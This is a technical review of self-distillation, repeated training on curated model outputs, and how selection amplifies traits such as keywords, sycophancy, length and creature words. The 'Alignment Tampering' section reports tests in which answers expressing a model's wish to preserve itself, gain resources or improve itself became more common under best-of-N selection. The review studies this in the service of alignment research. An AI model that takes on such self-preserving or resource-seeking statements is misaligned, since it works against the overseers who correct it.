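Extra context can also create a training signal. Distillation normally needs a stronger teacher, as *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) notes, but a model can serve as its own teacher if it has information that the student lacks. The student sees only the prompt. The teacher is the same model with privileged context $c$ added to its prompt, such as a worked solution, an error message or a critique. The student writes an answer, the teacher computes how likely it would have found each possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. One version of the loss is

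$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t})\big)$$

Without context, a teacher and student with the same parameters have identical distributions, so the loss is zero. With context, the signal for each token in the student's answer is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. If the student gave a token a probability of 20 percent, the signal is $\log 3$, or 1.10, when the teacher gives it 60 percent, and −1.39 when the teacher gives it 5 percent. Reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward typically gives every token in an answer the same credit, but this method can identify the step that went wrong.

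The method grew out of context distillation, which, as *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains, trains a model to behave as though it still had some helpful context after that context is removed. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues use an expert's example answer as the context and call their version self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT). On a test of choosing the right software tool, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42 percent of tasks without the example and 100 percent with it. A perfect score is unsurprising when the example contains the right answer, but the researchers also read 50 of the responses and found valid reasoning in all of them.

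The form of the context given to the teacher can affect how well self-distillation works. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) trained a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters on 282 mathematics problems. They gave the teacher either a reference solution or a critique that copied the student's correct steps word for word and rewrote the faulty ones. Average accuracy over 12 samples per problem peaked at 35.8 percent with the critique, 30.6 percent with the reference solution and 19.7 percent with GRPO. They found that the reference solution lowered the probability of tokens even in correct answers, because it phrased the argument differently, while the critique lowered it mainly around the errors.

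These results come from only 30 test problems, and Kara and Ersoy picked each method's best checkpoint using those same problems. The student also had outside help from a separate 32-billion-parameter critic that had seen the reference solution.

### Whether the gains carry over to new problems

Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, re-examined two prominent versions of the method and found much weaker results. One of them, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), shows the teacher a successful answer from the same batch and any error messages. Its original evaluation on LiveCodeBench v6 trained and tested on the same problems, holding out only some of each problem's unit tests. Adhinarta and colleagues instead held out whole problems. SDPO raised three models' scores by 17 to 18 points on held-out unit tests for the training problems. On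 the held-out problems, it lowered their scores by 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9 points, while GRPO raised them by 3.7, 4.9 and 2.6.

SDPO training on biology, chemistry, physics or materials science also lowered Qwen3-8B's average accuracy in the remaining subjects and tool use by 7.1 to 16.6 points, while GRPO raised it by about one point. When the model was trained on tool use instead, SDPO raised its average accuracy in the sciences by 0.9 points and GRPO lowered it by 2.1.

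The second version, on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), had produced gains in mathematics. Its teacher was given the reference solution and had Qwen3's thinking mode on, while the student had it off. Adhinarta and colleagues varied the teacher's solution and its thinking mode separately. With thinking off at test time, Qwen3-8B averaged 19.3 percent before training. Training with a thinking teacher raised this to 33.1 percent when the teacher had the right solution, 33.2 percent when it had the solution to a different problem, and 44.6 percent when it had none. With a non-thinking teacher, the student stayed at about 20 percent whatever the teacher was given. The student had mostly learned to write out long reasoning with thinking mode off. In one setting, about 70 percent of its answers contained a stray marker that normally ends the thinking section.

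Kara and Ersoy also paired a thinking teacher with a non-thinking student, and they did not test a condition without context. Qwen3-8B scored 11.5 points lower with the reference solution than with no solution, so the critique may have beaten the reference solution by five points partly because it did less harm.

*Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov, 2026) gives better evidence that context can help. The experiment kept thinking mode off throughout and used no answer key. Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote 32 solutions to each of 83 AMC problems. The teacher saw one solution that reached the majority answer and scored all 32, including those with other answers. Accuracy on the same problems rose from 66.0 to 76.5 percent, compared with 66.5 for SFT on solutions that matched the majority and 70.3 for TTRL. Accuracy also rose on tests the model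 had not trained on, from 32.5 to 39.5 percent on AIME 2024 and from 43.9 to 48.9 on GPQA Diamond. As with other uses of majority vote, performance got worse on problems where the majority was confidently wrong.

Jin and colleagues' comparison suggests that gains depend heavily on the task and the recipe. OPSD raised the average score across six benchmarks by 0.3 points and SDFT raised it by 2.2, but almost all of SDFT's gain came from an 11.7-point improvement in tool use. A recipe with five additional controls raised the average by 5.4 points. These controls included a slowly updated teacher and less weight on tokens where differently prompted teachers disagreed.

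### Forgetting less than with outside text

Fine-tuning on a new task often damages a model's existing skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Training on the model's own outputs should do less damage because the model already assigns them a high probability. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) pushes up the score of each training token in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. A token with a probability of 90 percent gets a push of 0.1, and one with a probability of 1 percent gets a push of 0.99. Outside text contains more of these low-probability tokens.

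Training on its own correct answers also moves the model less than training on outside solutions can. In the earlier example with methods A and B, a perfect fit to the model's own correct answers moves it 1.61 nats. If outside solutions all used a third method, which the model uses once in a thousand attempts, a perfect fit to them would move it 6.9 nats.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested whether this distance predicts forgetting. They trained a small network to tell even digits from odd ones and measured how much it forgot about recognising clothes. The KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, while the size of the parameter change explained at most 58 percent. In language models, the divergence explained 71 percent.

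They then compared training methods on chemistry questions. SFT on correct answers freshly sampled from the current model preserved old skills about as well as GRPO, and both preserved them better than SFT on answers from outside the model. Training on both right and wrong outside answers caused about as much forgetting as ordinary SFT. Fresh samples therefore seem to matter more for preserving old skills than training on wrong answers does.

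Samples drawn only once protect much less against losing accuracy on other tasks. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on correct answers sampled from the original model, and separately on correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy two small models lost, on average, on tasks outside the training set.

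| Model and training task | Own answers, sampled once | Larger model's answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, following instructions | 6.9 | 26.2 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, general knowledge | 34.6 | 28.9 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, arithmetic | 25.3 | 24.2 | −0.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, following instructions | 3.0 | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, general knowledge | 14.0 | 11.9 | 0.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, arithmetic | 19.5 | 29.5 | 0.9 |

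The model's own answers did less damage in only three of the six cases. One likely reason is that the 1.61-nat calculation assumes unlimited samples, whereas Chen and colleagues drew five per prompt and trained on the correct ones twice. A model that fits a few specific answers changes much more than one that fits the whole distribution of correct answers. When they drew new samples before each pass through the data, two Qwen models learned the new task about as well as with the larger model's answers and forgot little or nothing.

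Divergence also predicted forgetting less well in these experiments, with a correlation of 0.52. Llama diverged less from its starting point when it trained on its own general-knowledge answers than when it trained on the larger model's, but it forgot more.

SDFT draws fresh samples throughout training, and its teacher starts close to the student. In the tool-use experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues measured a divergence from the original model of 0.68 nats for the teacher when shown an example, compared with 1.26 nats for a model fine-tuned directly on the examples. When they taught one model three skills in turn, SDFT preserved the earlier skills, while ordinary SFT made the model worse at each skill as soon as training moved to the next. But SDPO also trains on fresh samples, and Adhinarta and colleagues found that it lowered scores outside the training subject by up to 16.6 points. In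 both methods, the student's samples determine only where the teacher gives feedback, and a teacher whose context makes it very different from the student can still cause a lot of forgetting.

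## Repeating the process over many rounds

Drawing fresh samples for each round limits forgetting, but it also means every round selects from outputs that earlier rounds have shaped, so even a slight preference in the selector can compound. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out where this loop ends if the selector's preferences never change.

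The motivating example is image generators. Midjourney offers four images for each prompt, and the user picks one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB collects these enlarged images, so a developer who trains a new generator on it is running a round of selection, perhaps without meaning to.

### Convergence on the highest reward

In Ferbach and colleagues' theory, a user sees $K$ samples from the current model $p_t$ and picks sample $x_k$ with probability

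$$\frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{r(x_j)}}$$

where the reward $r$ measures how much the user likes an output. With two samples, this is the same formula that developers use to fit reward models to human comparisons. The next model learns only from the picks. Given unlimited data and a perfect fit, its distribution is

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,H_t(x), \qquad H_t(x) = K\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{w(x)}{w(x) + w(x_2) + \dots + w(x_K)}\right]$$

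where $w(x) = e^{r(x)}$ and the average runs over the $K-1$ samples $x_2, \dots, x_K$ that compete with $x$. Since $H_t$ cannot exceed $K$, one round makes an output at most $K$ times as likely. Suppose half of a model's outputs have a reward of 1 and the other half have a reward of 0. One round raises the share of the better half to 62 percent with $K = 2$, to 68 percent with $K = 4$, and towards 73 percent as $K$ grows.

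When $K$ is very large, each round simply multiplies an output's probability by $e^{r(x)}$ and rescales, as reward-weighted regression does with $\beta = 1$. After $t$ rounds,

$$p_t(x) \propto p_0(x)\,e^{t\,r(x)}$$

This is the optimum of RLHF with a KL penalty of weight $\beta = 1/t$, so each round weakens the pull towards the starting model. In the example, the better half leads the other by 2.7 to 1 after one round and by 22,000 to 1 after ten. If the rewards differed by only 0.1, the lead would be 2.7 to 1 after ten rounds and 148 to 1 after fifty.

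The case $K = 2$ shows why the average reward keeps rising. Write $a$ and $b$ for the values of $e^r$ for the two samples. A random choice between them gives $(a+b)/2$ on average, while the user's choice gives $(a^2+b^2)/(a+b)$. The difference is

$$\frac{(a-b)^2}{2(a+b)}$$

which is positive unless the two samples are equally good, and grows as they become more different. For any $K$, Ferbach and colleagues proved that

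$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[e^r] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_t[e^r] + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t[e^r]}{e^{r_*}}$$

where $r_*$ is the highest reward that the first model can reach. The average of $e^r$ therefore rises by at least a fixed multiple of its variance. It can never exceed $e^{r_*}$, so the increases have a finite sum and the variance must shrink to zero. The model also can't settle at a mediocre reward. The share of outputs near the top never falls from one round to the next, and while the average stays below the top, those outputs keep the variance above zero.

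In the limit, only outputs with the top reward $r_*$ remain, in the same proportions relative to each other as in the first model. The loop cannot reach better outputs that the first model would never have produced. With a perfect yes/no selector, all accepted answers have the same reward, so an ideal loop would reach its end point in one round. Real models can keep narrowing after that, because they fit their data imperfectly and because rare answers can drop out of a finite sample by chance.

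### Ten rounds on small photographs

Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks. They started with a generator trained on the 50,000 training images. In each of ten rounds, it produced 50,000 new images, a simulated user kept 2,500, and the generator trained on those alone. The rewards came from an image classifier with 92 percent accuracy.

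In one run, the reward was five times the classifier's estimated probability that an image showed an airplane. An image with a probability of 1 therefore had $e^5$, or about 148, times the weight of an image with a probability of 0, and the generator's output collapsed to airplanes.

In another run, the reward depended on the classifier's confidence in its top prediction. This reward did not target any particular class, and a developer might choose it just to remove blurry or ambiguous images. But the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the class proportions became more unequal with each round. Three independent runs gave similar curves.

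Individual images did not seem to get worse. Precision, the share of generated images that resemble real ones, went up. But the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the whole set of generated images with the real set, got much worse. Ferbach and colleagues attribute this mostly to the unequal classes. A developer who inspected the images one at a time could easily have missed the problem.

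### Holding the model in place with reference data

Mixing reference data into every round can prevent the collapse. If $\lambda$ is the ratio of selected samples to reference data, the update becomes

$$p_{t+1}(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x) + \lambda\,p_t(x)\,H_t(x)}{1+\lambda}$$

The reference distribution $p_{\text{ref}}$ can be real data or samples from the starting model, and the loop starts from it.

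The bound on how far the model can move follows from the fact that $H_t$ never exceeds $K$. Suppose that no output is currently more than $M$ times as likely as in the reference data. After one more round, that ratio is at most $(1 + \lambda K M)/(1+\lambda)$, which equals $M$ when

$$M = \frac{1}{1-\lambda(K-1)}$$

The ratio therefore never grows beyond this value, which gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}) \le -\log\big(1-\lambda(K-1)\big)$$

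for any number of rounds, provided that $\lambda < 1/(K-1)$. In other words, selected samples must make up less than $1/K$ of the training data. With $K = 4$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, one training example in six is a selected sample. No output can then become more than 2.5 times as likely as in the reference data, and the divergence stays below 0.92 nats. Ferbach and colleagues also proved that the average of $e^r$ stays above its starting value, so the model keeps some of the benefit of selection.

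The condition becomes stricter as $K$ grows. With $K = 30$, selected samples could make up no more than about 3 percent of the data. But the bound describes the worst case, and real training loops may remain stable with a much larger share. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with confidence as the reward, Ferbach and colleagues set $\lambda$ to one half, so two thirds of the training images were real. The classes stayed roughly even, and the average reward rose before levelling off. The simulated user kept one image in 20, so $K$ was probably about 20. The bound would then require $\lambda$ below 1/19, so the theorem probably does not explain why this run was stable.

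Reference data cannot keep a model exactly at the real distribution while selection continues. If real images have different rewards, selection moves the model away from that distribution in every round, so the model can at best reach a stable compromise. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) extends the theory to users who disagree and choose inconsistently. With reference data and unlimited candidates, the model still converges to a fixed point. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) argues that real data only partly restore variety, and proposes alternating between conflicting rewards from round to round.

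### Models that train on each other's outputs

Models on the web also train on each other's outputs. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, analysed two models that train on real data, unselected samples and users' picks, with some samples coming from the other model. They proved that the pair converges to a stable point if both models use enough real data. But collecting more user picks for one model can make it less aligned with its own users' preferences, which does not happen in the theory for a single model.

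Zhang and colleagues tested this with two image generators trained on CIFAR-10. Simulated users of one generator preferred warm colours, and those of the other preferred cool colours. Each generator trained on 8,000 images per round, half of them real and half picked by users. The researchers then gave the warm generator 2,000 more picked images per round. Its final reward rose in the settings where at most 30 percent of its synthetic data came from the cool generator. In a setting where the cool generator supplied more, the additional picks lowered the reward because they brought in too much of the other group's taste. When both generators depended heavily on each other, rewards stayed low and additional picks made little difference.

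Conflicting tastes are one possible cause, and strong influence between the models is another. In a simpler simulation, adding picks for one model raised the other's reward when the two models influenced each other weakly and lowered it when the influence was strong. The immediate effect of the picks was favourable in both cases, but when the influence was strong, repeated exchanges between the models reversed it.

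Using several models can also slow degradation. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) divided a fixed amount of data among 1, 2, 4 or 16 language models and repeatedly trained them on their collective outputs. The smallest groups predicted text best at first but got worse quickly. The group of 16 started badly because each model had little data, then improved. Groups of four did best on average over ten rounds. The best number of models increased with the number of rounds, so a developer who plans only one or two rounds would gain little from dividing the data.

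### Preferences that change with exposure

People may come to like what a model shows them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds this effect to the theory by having users' tastes move slightly towards the model's average output after each round.

Suppose users like two kinds of output equally, and the model produces the first kind 55 percent of the time. If users' tastes stay fixed, selection leaves that share unchanged. If their tastes instead move 1 percent of the way towards the model's output each round, the first kind's share grows. With a very large $K$ and the same sensitivity to rewards as in Wei and colleagues' main experiments, it reaches 61 percent after 10 rounds, 88 percent after 20 and 99.9 percent after 30. If the second kind had started at 55 percent, its share would have grown in the same way.

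If the model trains only on users' picks, the process can end with the model producing any single output and nothing else, and with users' tastes adapted to that output. Wei and colleagues proved that an output takes over if it starts with a large enough lead in both the model's output and the users' tastes. The proof requires it to make up more than three quarters of the model's output at the start, so it does not cover small leads like the one in the example.

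In a CIFAR-10 experiment, about 10 percent of the generator's images showed airplanes at first. That share rose above 95 percent in 20 rounds when the simulated users initially preferred only airplanes, and the generator produced mostly cats when they initially preferred cats. When real images made up 90 percent of the training data, the classes stayed close to even in both cases.

Wei and colleagues also proved that, with enough reference data, the process reaches the same end point from any start. But at the sensitivity used in these experiments, the theorem applies only if fewer than one training example in ten billion comes from the model. They acknowledge that the constants describe the worst case, and the experiments are much stronger evidence than the theorem for stability at practical mixing rates.

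The choice of reference data also affects the output. Wei and colleagues wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to make up at least 8 percent of the output, although users initially preferred airplanes. When an even mix of real images supplied half of the training data, the four classes each ended up at between 5.9 and 7.7 percent. A reference set designed to protect them kept all four above 8 percent while supplying only a third of the data. This approach works only if the developer knows in advance which classes need protection.

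### Accuracy and variety in language models

Training language models against an answer key is a useful test of the theory, because an ideal yes/no selector should leave the mix of correct answers unchanged after the first round. In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2025) fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on existing solutions. They then trained the models on the models' own answers for up to four more rounds, sampling 50 answers per problem. One version used SFT on correct answers, another used DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, and a third alternated between the two methods.

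Accuracy generally rose, though it tended to level off or fall slightly in the last rounds, much as it did with ReST-EM. With SFT, Llama 2 improved from 41.6 to 53.9 percent on grade-school mathematics.

Over the same rounds, Mistral-7B's answers became less varied on every measure Wu and colleagues used. This held for both correct and incorrect answers and for all three training methods. After each round, they drew 50 answers per problem and measured how much the answers differed in wording and meaning. For grade-school mathematics, they also counted distinct equations. They call the combination of rising accuracy and declining abilities elsewhere "self-improvement reversal".

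The narrowing among correct answers is greater than Ferbach and colleagues' theory predicts for an ideal yes/no selector. Finite samples and imperfect fitting probably explain part of it. Wu and colleagues' models may also have accumulated more changes because each round continued training the previous round's model, whereas ReST-EM restarted from the pretrained model each round. Wu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

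Restarting from the original model each round does not always prevent the loss of variety. *Break Step* (2026) studied a loop in which a language model continues 4,200 passages, a quality filter keeps 2,100 of the continuations, and a fresh copy of the original model trains on them. Vocabulary and phrasing still became less varied. Two StableLM models were among those that lost variety fastest, while SmolLM2-1.7B, which is similar in size, lost it slowest, so the speed depends on more than the filter.

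Later rounds of training seem to improve single-answer accuracy mostly by making the model produce correct answers more reliably, rather than by teaching it to solve new problems. Wu and colleagues collected the problems that a later Mistral model solved in one greedy attempt and the first fine-tuned model did not. When they drew up to 64 samples from the first model, it solved nearly all of these problems. This test is weaker on multiple-choice questions, where 64 attempts will often include a lucky guess, but the pattern also appeared in mathematics and programming.

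Wu and colleagues repeatedly trained Mistral on grade-school mathematics and tested it on competition algebra, which has five levels of difficulty. Rounds of SFT, alone or alternating with DPO, lowered overall accuracy. DPO alone raised it, but mainly on easier problems. The accuracy gap between the easiest and hardest levels widened with all three methods.

These losses do not always reduce pass@k. A model that forgets method B but keeps method A can still solve the problem. Pass@k falls only when the model loses every method that works, or when the remaining ones become too rare to appear in $k$ samples.

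Pass@k fell little or not at all over repeated rounds in several experiments. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on problems that require filtering, transforming and counting integers. One run drew 192 samples per problem from the original model and trained on the correct ones. Another spread the same total number of samples over three rounds, drawing each batch from the latest model.

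| Model | Accuracy, one greedy answer | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.3% | 98.0% |
| One round | 66.9% | 95.3% |
| Three rounds | 70.1% | 96.7% |

The pass@64 figures come from only 100 problems, so the differences may be noise, but they don't suggest that the extra rounds reduced coverage. The total number of samples was the same, so the additional accuracy came from sampling updated models. GRPO reached 77.8 percent on the same problems, and its gain over the one-round model was more than twice that of the three-round model. Chaudhry notes that GRPO also learns from wrong answers and refreshes its samples 300 times.

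Coverage can hold steady even when the model judges its own answers. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma 3 4B judge its own solutions to puzzles about who is lying and who is telling the truth, then trained it on the results with DPO. With the best acceptance threshold in each round, accuracy rose from 31.0 percent to 40.7, 43.3 and 44.1 percent over three rounds, while coverage, measured by pass@32, stayed flat. Selecting solutions with an answer key in the third round instead raised accuracy to 52.6 percent. The model could still learn much more from its own samples, but its judgments had become too unreliable to select the right ones.

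Coverage can even grow when the checker is dependable. *OptProver* (2026) used several rounds of expert iteration to train a model to write formal mathematical proofs. Both pass@1 and pass@32 rose sharply in the first round and more slowly afterwards. For shortening existing proofs, *ProofOptimizer* (2025) found that reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, while expert iteration kept more variety and did better with 32.

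However, a model can lose coverage even when its outputs are varied. Rath (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, trained a small Qwen model on grade-school mathematics with GRPO, and separately with SFT on the shortest correct answer among its samples. The GRPO model's correct solutions were 15 percent less varied in wording, but it solved about as many hard problems as the original model, while the SFT model solved significantly fewer.

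## How selection strengthens traits nobody asked for

When Rath kept only the shortest correct answers, the selection also favoured other traits that short answers tend to share. Every selector has side effects like this, and a short formula gives their size.

### The covariance rule

Let $t(y)$ be 1 if an answer has a certain trait and 0 if it doesn't. The average of $t$ over the model's answers is the trait's share, $s$. As before, $a(y)$ is the chance that the selector keeps the answer. An ideal round weights each answer by $a/\mathbb{E}[a]$, so the new share is $s' = \mathbb{E}[t\,a]/\mathbb{E}[a]$. Subtracting the old share gives

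$$s' - s = \frac{\mathbb{E}[t\,a] - \mathbb{E}[t]\,\mathbb{E}[a]}{\mathbb{E}[a]} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(t, a)}{\mathbb{E}[a]}$$

The denominator is the pass rate. The covariance is positive if the selector accepts answers with the trait more often than answers without it, and negative if less often. The formula does not depend on why the selector favors or disfavors the trait. In the pen example, the test does not check the greeting, but if answers that open with "Great question!" are right more often, the greeting spreads. Biologists use the same expression in the Price equation, which describes how natural selection changes the average of an inherited trait.

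If the selector accepts a fraction $a_1$ of answers with the trait and $a_0$ of those without it, the rule becomes a statement about odds:

$$\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \frac{a_1}{a_0}\cdot\frac{s}{1-s}$$

Suppose 20 percent of answers have the trait, and the selector accepts 60 percent of those and 40 percent of the rest. The pass rate is 44 percent and the covariance is $0.2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.032$. Dividing the covariance by the pass rate gives a rise of 7.3 points, which brings the share to 27 percent. Each round multiplies the odds by 1.5, so the share reaches 65 percent after five rounds and 94 percent after ten. With acceptance rates of 52 and 48 percent, the share would still reach 36 percent after ten rounds.

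These figures hold if the acceptance rates stay fixed, which is realistic for a judge whose verdicts are partly random. With an exact answer key, an ideal loop stops changing after one round, so the trait would stay at 27 percent.

The rule applies to each prompt separately, and pooling prompts can create a correlation between a trait and acceptance that doesn't exist within any single prompt. Suppose half the prompts are easy, with a 90 percent pass rate, and half are hard, with a 10 percent pass rate. The model uses a greeting in 40 percent of its answers to easy prompts and in none of its answers to hard ones. The greeting doesn't affect acceptance on any prompt, but it appears in 20 percent of all samples and 36 percent of the accepted ones, because most accepted samples come from easy prompts. A model that fitted each prompt perfectly would greet users no more often than before, but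 a real network generalises across prompts and might start greeting people who ask hard questions.

### Weak and strong selection

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves versions of the rule for graded scores. For best-of-N, the acceptance rate $a$ is $u^{N-1}$ and the pass rate is $1/N$, so the trait's share changes by $N\,\mathrm{Cov}(t, u^{N-1})$. For RLHF with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the weight $e^{r/\beta}$ replaces the acceptance rate. When $\beta$ is large, selection is weak and the change is roughly $\mathrm{Cov}(t, r)/\beta$, so its direction depends only on whether answers with the trait have a higher average score than answers without it.

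Strong selection depends on the top scores instead, and can change a trait's frequency in the opposite direction. Suppose half of a model's answers have a trait. One in ten of these scores 10 and the rest score 0, while every answer without the trait scores 5. The trait lowers the average score, and its share falls to 30 percent among best-of-2 winners and 23 percent among best-of-4 winners. But with 16 samples, at least one is likely to score 10, so the share rises to 56 percent, and with 64 samples it reaches 96 percent. A developer who tested only a small $N$ would conclude that selection was removing the trait.

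Shapira and colleagues also trace the score gap to the human comparisons behind the reward model. If the reward model can fit those comparisons exactly, it gives answers with the trait a higher average score when the average log-odds of people preferring them are above zero. Selection can therefore weaken a trait that wins most of its comparisons. For example, a trait with a 55 percent chance of winning each of nine comparisons and a 1 percent chance of winning a tenth has average log-odds of about −0.28.

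### A keyword that came with quality

In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee test what happens when a pointless trait accompanies good answers. They built a language model whose better answers tended to contain the word "AI", even when the question was unrelated to AI. They then gave it standard preference training. For each of 5,120 prompts, GPT-4.1 ranked four of the model's answers by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst became a training pair for a reward model.

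When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1, acting as the judge, chose the one without the keyword "AI" 79 percent of the time. But in 41 percent of the training pairs, only the winning answer contained the keyword, while only the losing answer contained it in about one pair in 800. The pairs recorded which answer won but not why, so the reward model trained on them learned the opposite of GPT-4.1's preference. It scored the answer with the keyword higher in 77 percent of cases where the content was similar.

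Hahm and colleagues measured the share of answers containing the keyword under three ways of using these preferences. Best-of-N selection raised it from 0.20 with one sample to 0.60 with 16. PPO and DPO each raised it from 0.19 to 1.00. GPT-4.1's quality scores for the answers also rose, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the run was successful.

A survey of 20 people, who picked the best and worst of four answers for about 1,000 prompts, found the same link. In 36 percent of cases, the best answer had the keyword and the worst did not, while the reverse was true in 1.3 percent.

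Hahm and colleagues repeated the best-of-N test with four outside reward models, all of which scored the keyword-free version higher when content was similar. The keyword still became more common as $N$ grew, because the reward models selected for quality and the better outputs contained the keyword more often.

How much the keyword spread depended heavily on how strongly it was linked to answer quality. When answers with the keyword were only slightly better than the others, their share rose from 11 percent to 33 percent as $N$ went from 1 to 16. The share did not rise when answers with and without the keyword were about equally good. This control is the clearest evidence for the covariance rule, because it removed the link to quality but kept the same trait and procedure.

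The effect extends beyond a harmless word. In nine further tests, the better answers promoted Tesla, Coca-Cola or Nike; contained propaganda for sexism, populism or militarism; or included statements in which the model sought to preserve itself, gain resources or improve its own abilities. Best-of-N selection made all nine traits more common.

The best-of-N results come from selection at inference, and Hahm and colleagues did not fine-tune on the winners. Doing so would make the model use the keyword more often even without selection. A model that fitted the best-of-16 winners perfectly would use the keyword in 60 percent of single answers, and the next round would start from that rate. They did not test how much of this a real model would learn from one round, but the PPO and DPO runs show that training on the same preferences can raise the trait's frequency to 100 percent.

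A biased reward model can also affect models that have no such link. When Hahm and colleagues trained reward models on the biased preferences and used them to train two ordinary models with PPO, the keyword's share rose from 10.0 to 21.4 percent in a Qwen model and from 11.0 to 15.0 percent in a Llama model. These increases are much smaller, but they mean preference data from one model can pass that model's quirks to another.

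### Remedies that cost quality

Hahm and colleagues tried three reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features. Under PPO, the keyword reached 100 percent with WARM, which averages the parameters of several reward models. It reached only 59 percent with InfoRM, which compresses the information available to the reward model, and 67 percent with RRM, which augments the training data to separate relevant features from irrelevant ones. But answers from the model trained with WARM beat the starting model's more than 90 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for InfoRM and 70 percent for RRM. Under best-of-N selection, the keyword spread at nearly the same rate with all three.

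Collecting new preferences, as Meta did to keep Llama 2's reward model accurate, took several iterations to slow the keyword's spread. Over the first three iterations, the keyword spread about as fast as before. By the fifth, it had mostly stopped spreading, but quality also improved more slowly. The best models from earlier iterations used the keyword in almost every answer, so both answers in a new pair usually contained it. Such pairs don't train the reward model to favour the keyword, but they only gradually dilute the earlier pairs that do.

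The covariance rule explains why quality suffered. If nearly all of a model's good answers have a trait, any selector that raises quality will also raise the trait's share. A better selector cannot fix this unless the samples include good answers without the trait.

The bias is also difficult to detect. Hahm and colleagues looked for prompts whose answers fell into two distinct groups with different rewards. Their test flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the biased model and two for an ordinary one. But when used to identify the affected prompts, it had a false positive rate of 56 percent. It would also do worse with a milder link, where the groups overlap.

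### Goblins in ChatGPT

Hahm and colleagues deliberately made their link strong, and they leave open whether anything similar arises in normal training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a milder case in deployed models. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent and "gremlin" by 52 percent. The models were putting creatures into their metaphors, and later versions did so more often.

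OpenAI traced the habit of mentioning goblins to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions, so the word was about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others. One reward used in reinforcement learning was meant to encourage a playful style. In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other outputs for the same task. The audit does not show whether the reward favored the words themselves or other playful features of the same outputs, but the words would spread in either case.

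The training applied the reward only under the Nerdy personality, but mentions without that personality rose by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI describes a loop in which rewarded outputs contain the habit, the model produces it more often, and some of those outputs become later SFT data. GPT-5.5's SFT data contained many goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI did not report how much of the spread came from reusing outputs and how much from reinforcement learning.

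OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so the company added an instruction to its coding tool to suppress the habit. Mentions of goblins are easy to notice, but a preference for a certain sentence rhythm could spread in the same way without prompting complaints.

### Length and confidence

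Length is the best-known trait that affects scores. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that models trained with PPO gave longer answers, approaching their maximum length, and attributes such growth to human raters' preference for detail.

Newer reward models may have the opposite bias, against long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on grade-school mathematics and measured how often each scored a correct answer above a wrong one, first with correct answers of about 171 words and then with wordier versions of about 477. An older model based on DeBERTa did better when the correct answer was long. Several newer models did worse, and sometimes favoured a short wrong answer over a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference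 for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

Selection compares answers to the same prompt, so its effect on length depends on how length and reward are correlated among those answers. Fein and colleagues drew 64 answers to each of 512 general requests and found an average correlation of 0.10, ignoring its sign. If length and reward were both normally distributed, the highest-scoring answer would have a reward about 2.3 standard deviations above average, and its length would differ from the average by about 0.23 standard deviations. One round of selection would change length only slightly, but the changes could add up over several rounds with the same reward model. Removing the direction that encodes length from the reward model's internal activations reduced the correlation to 0.04.

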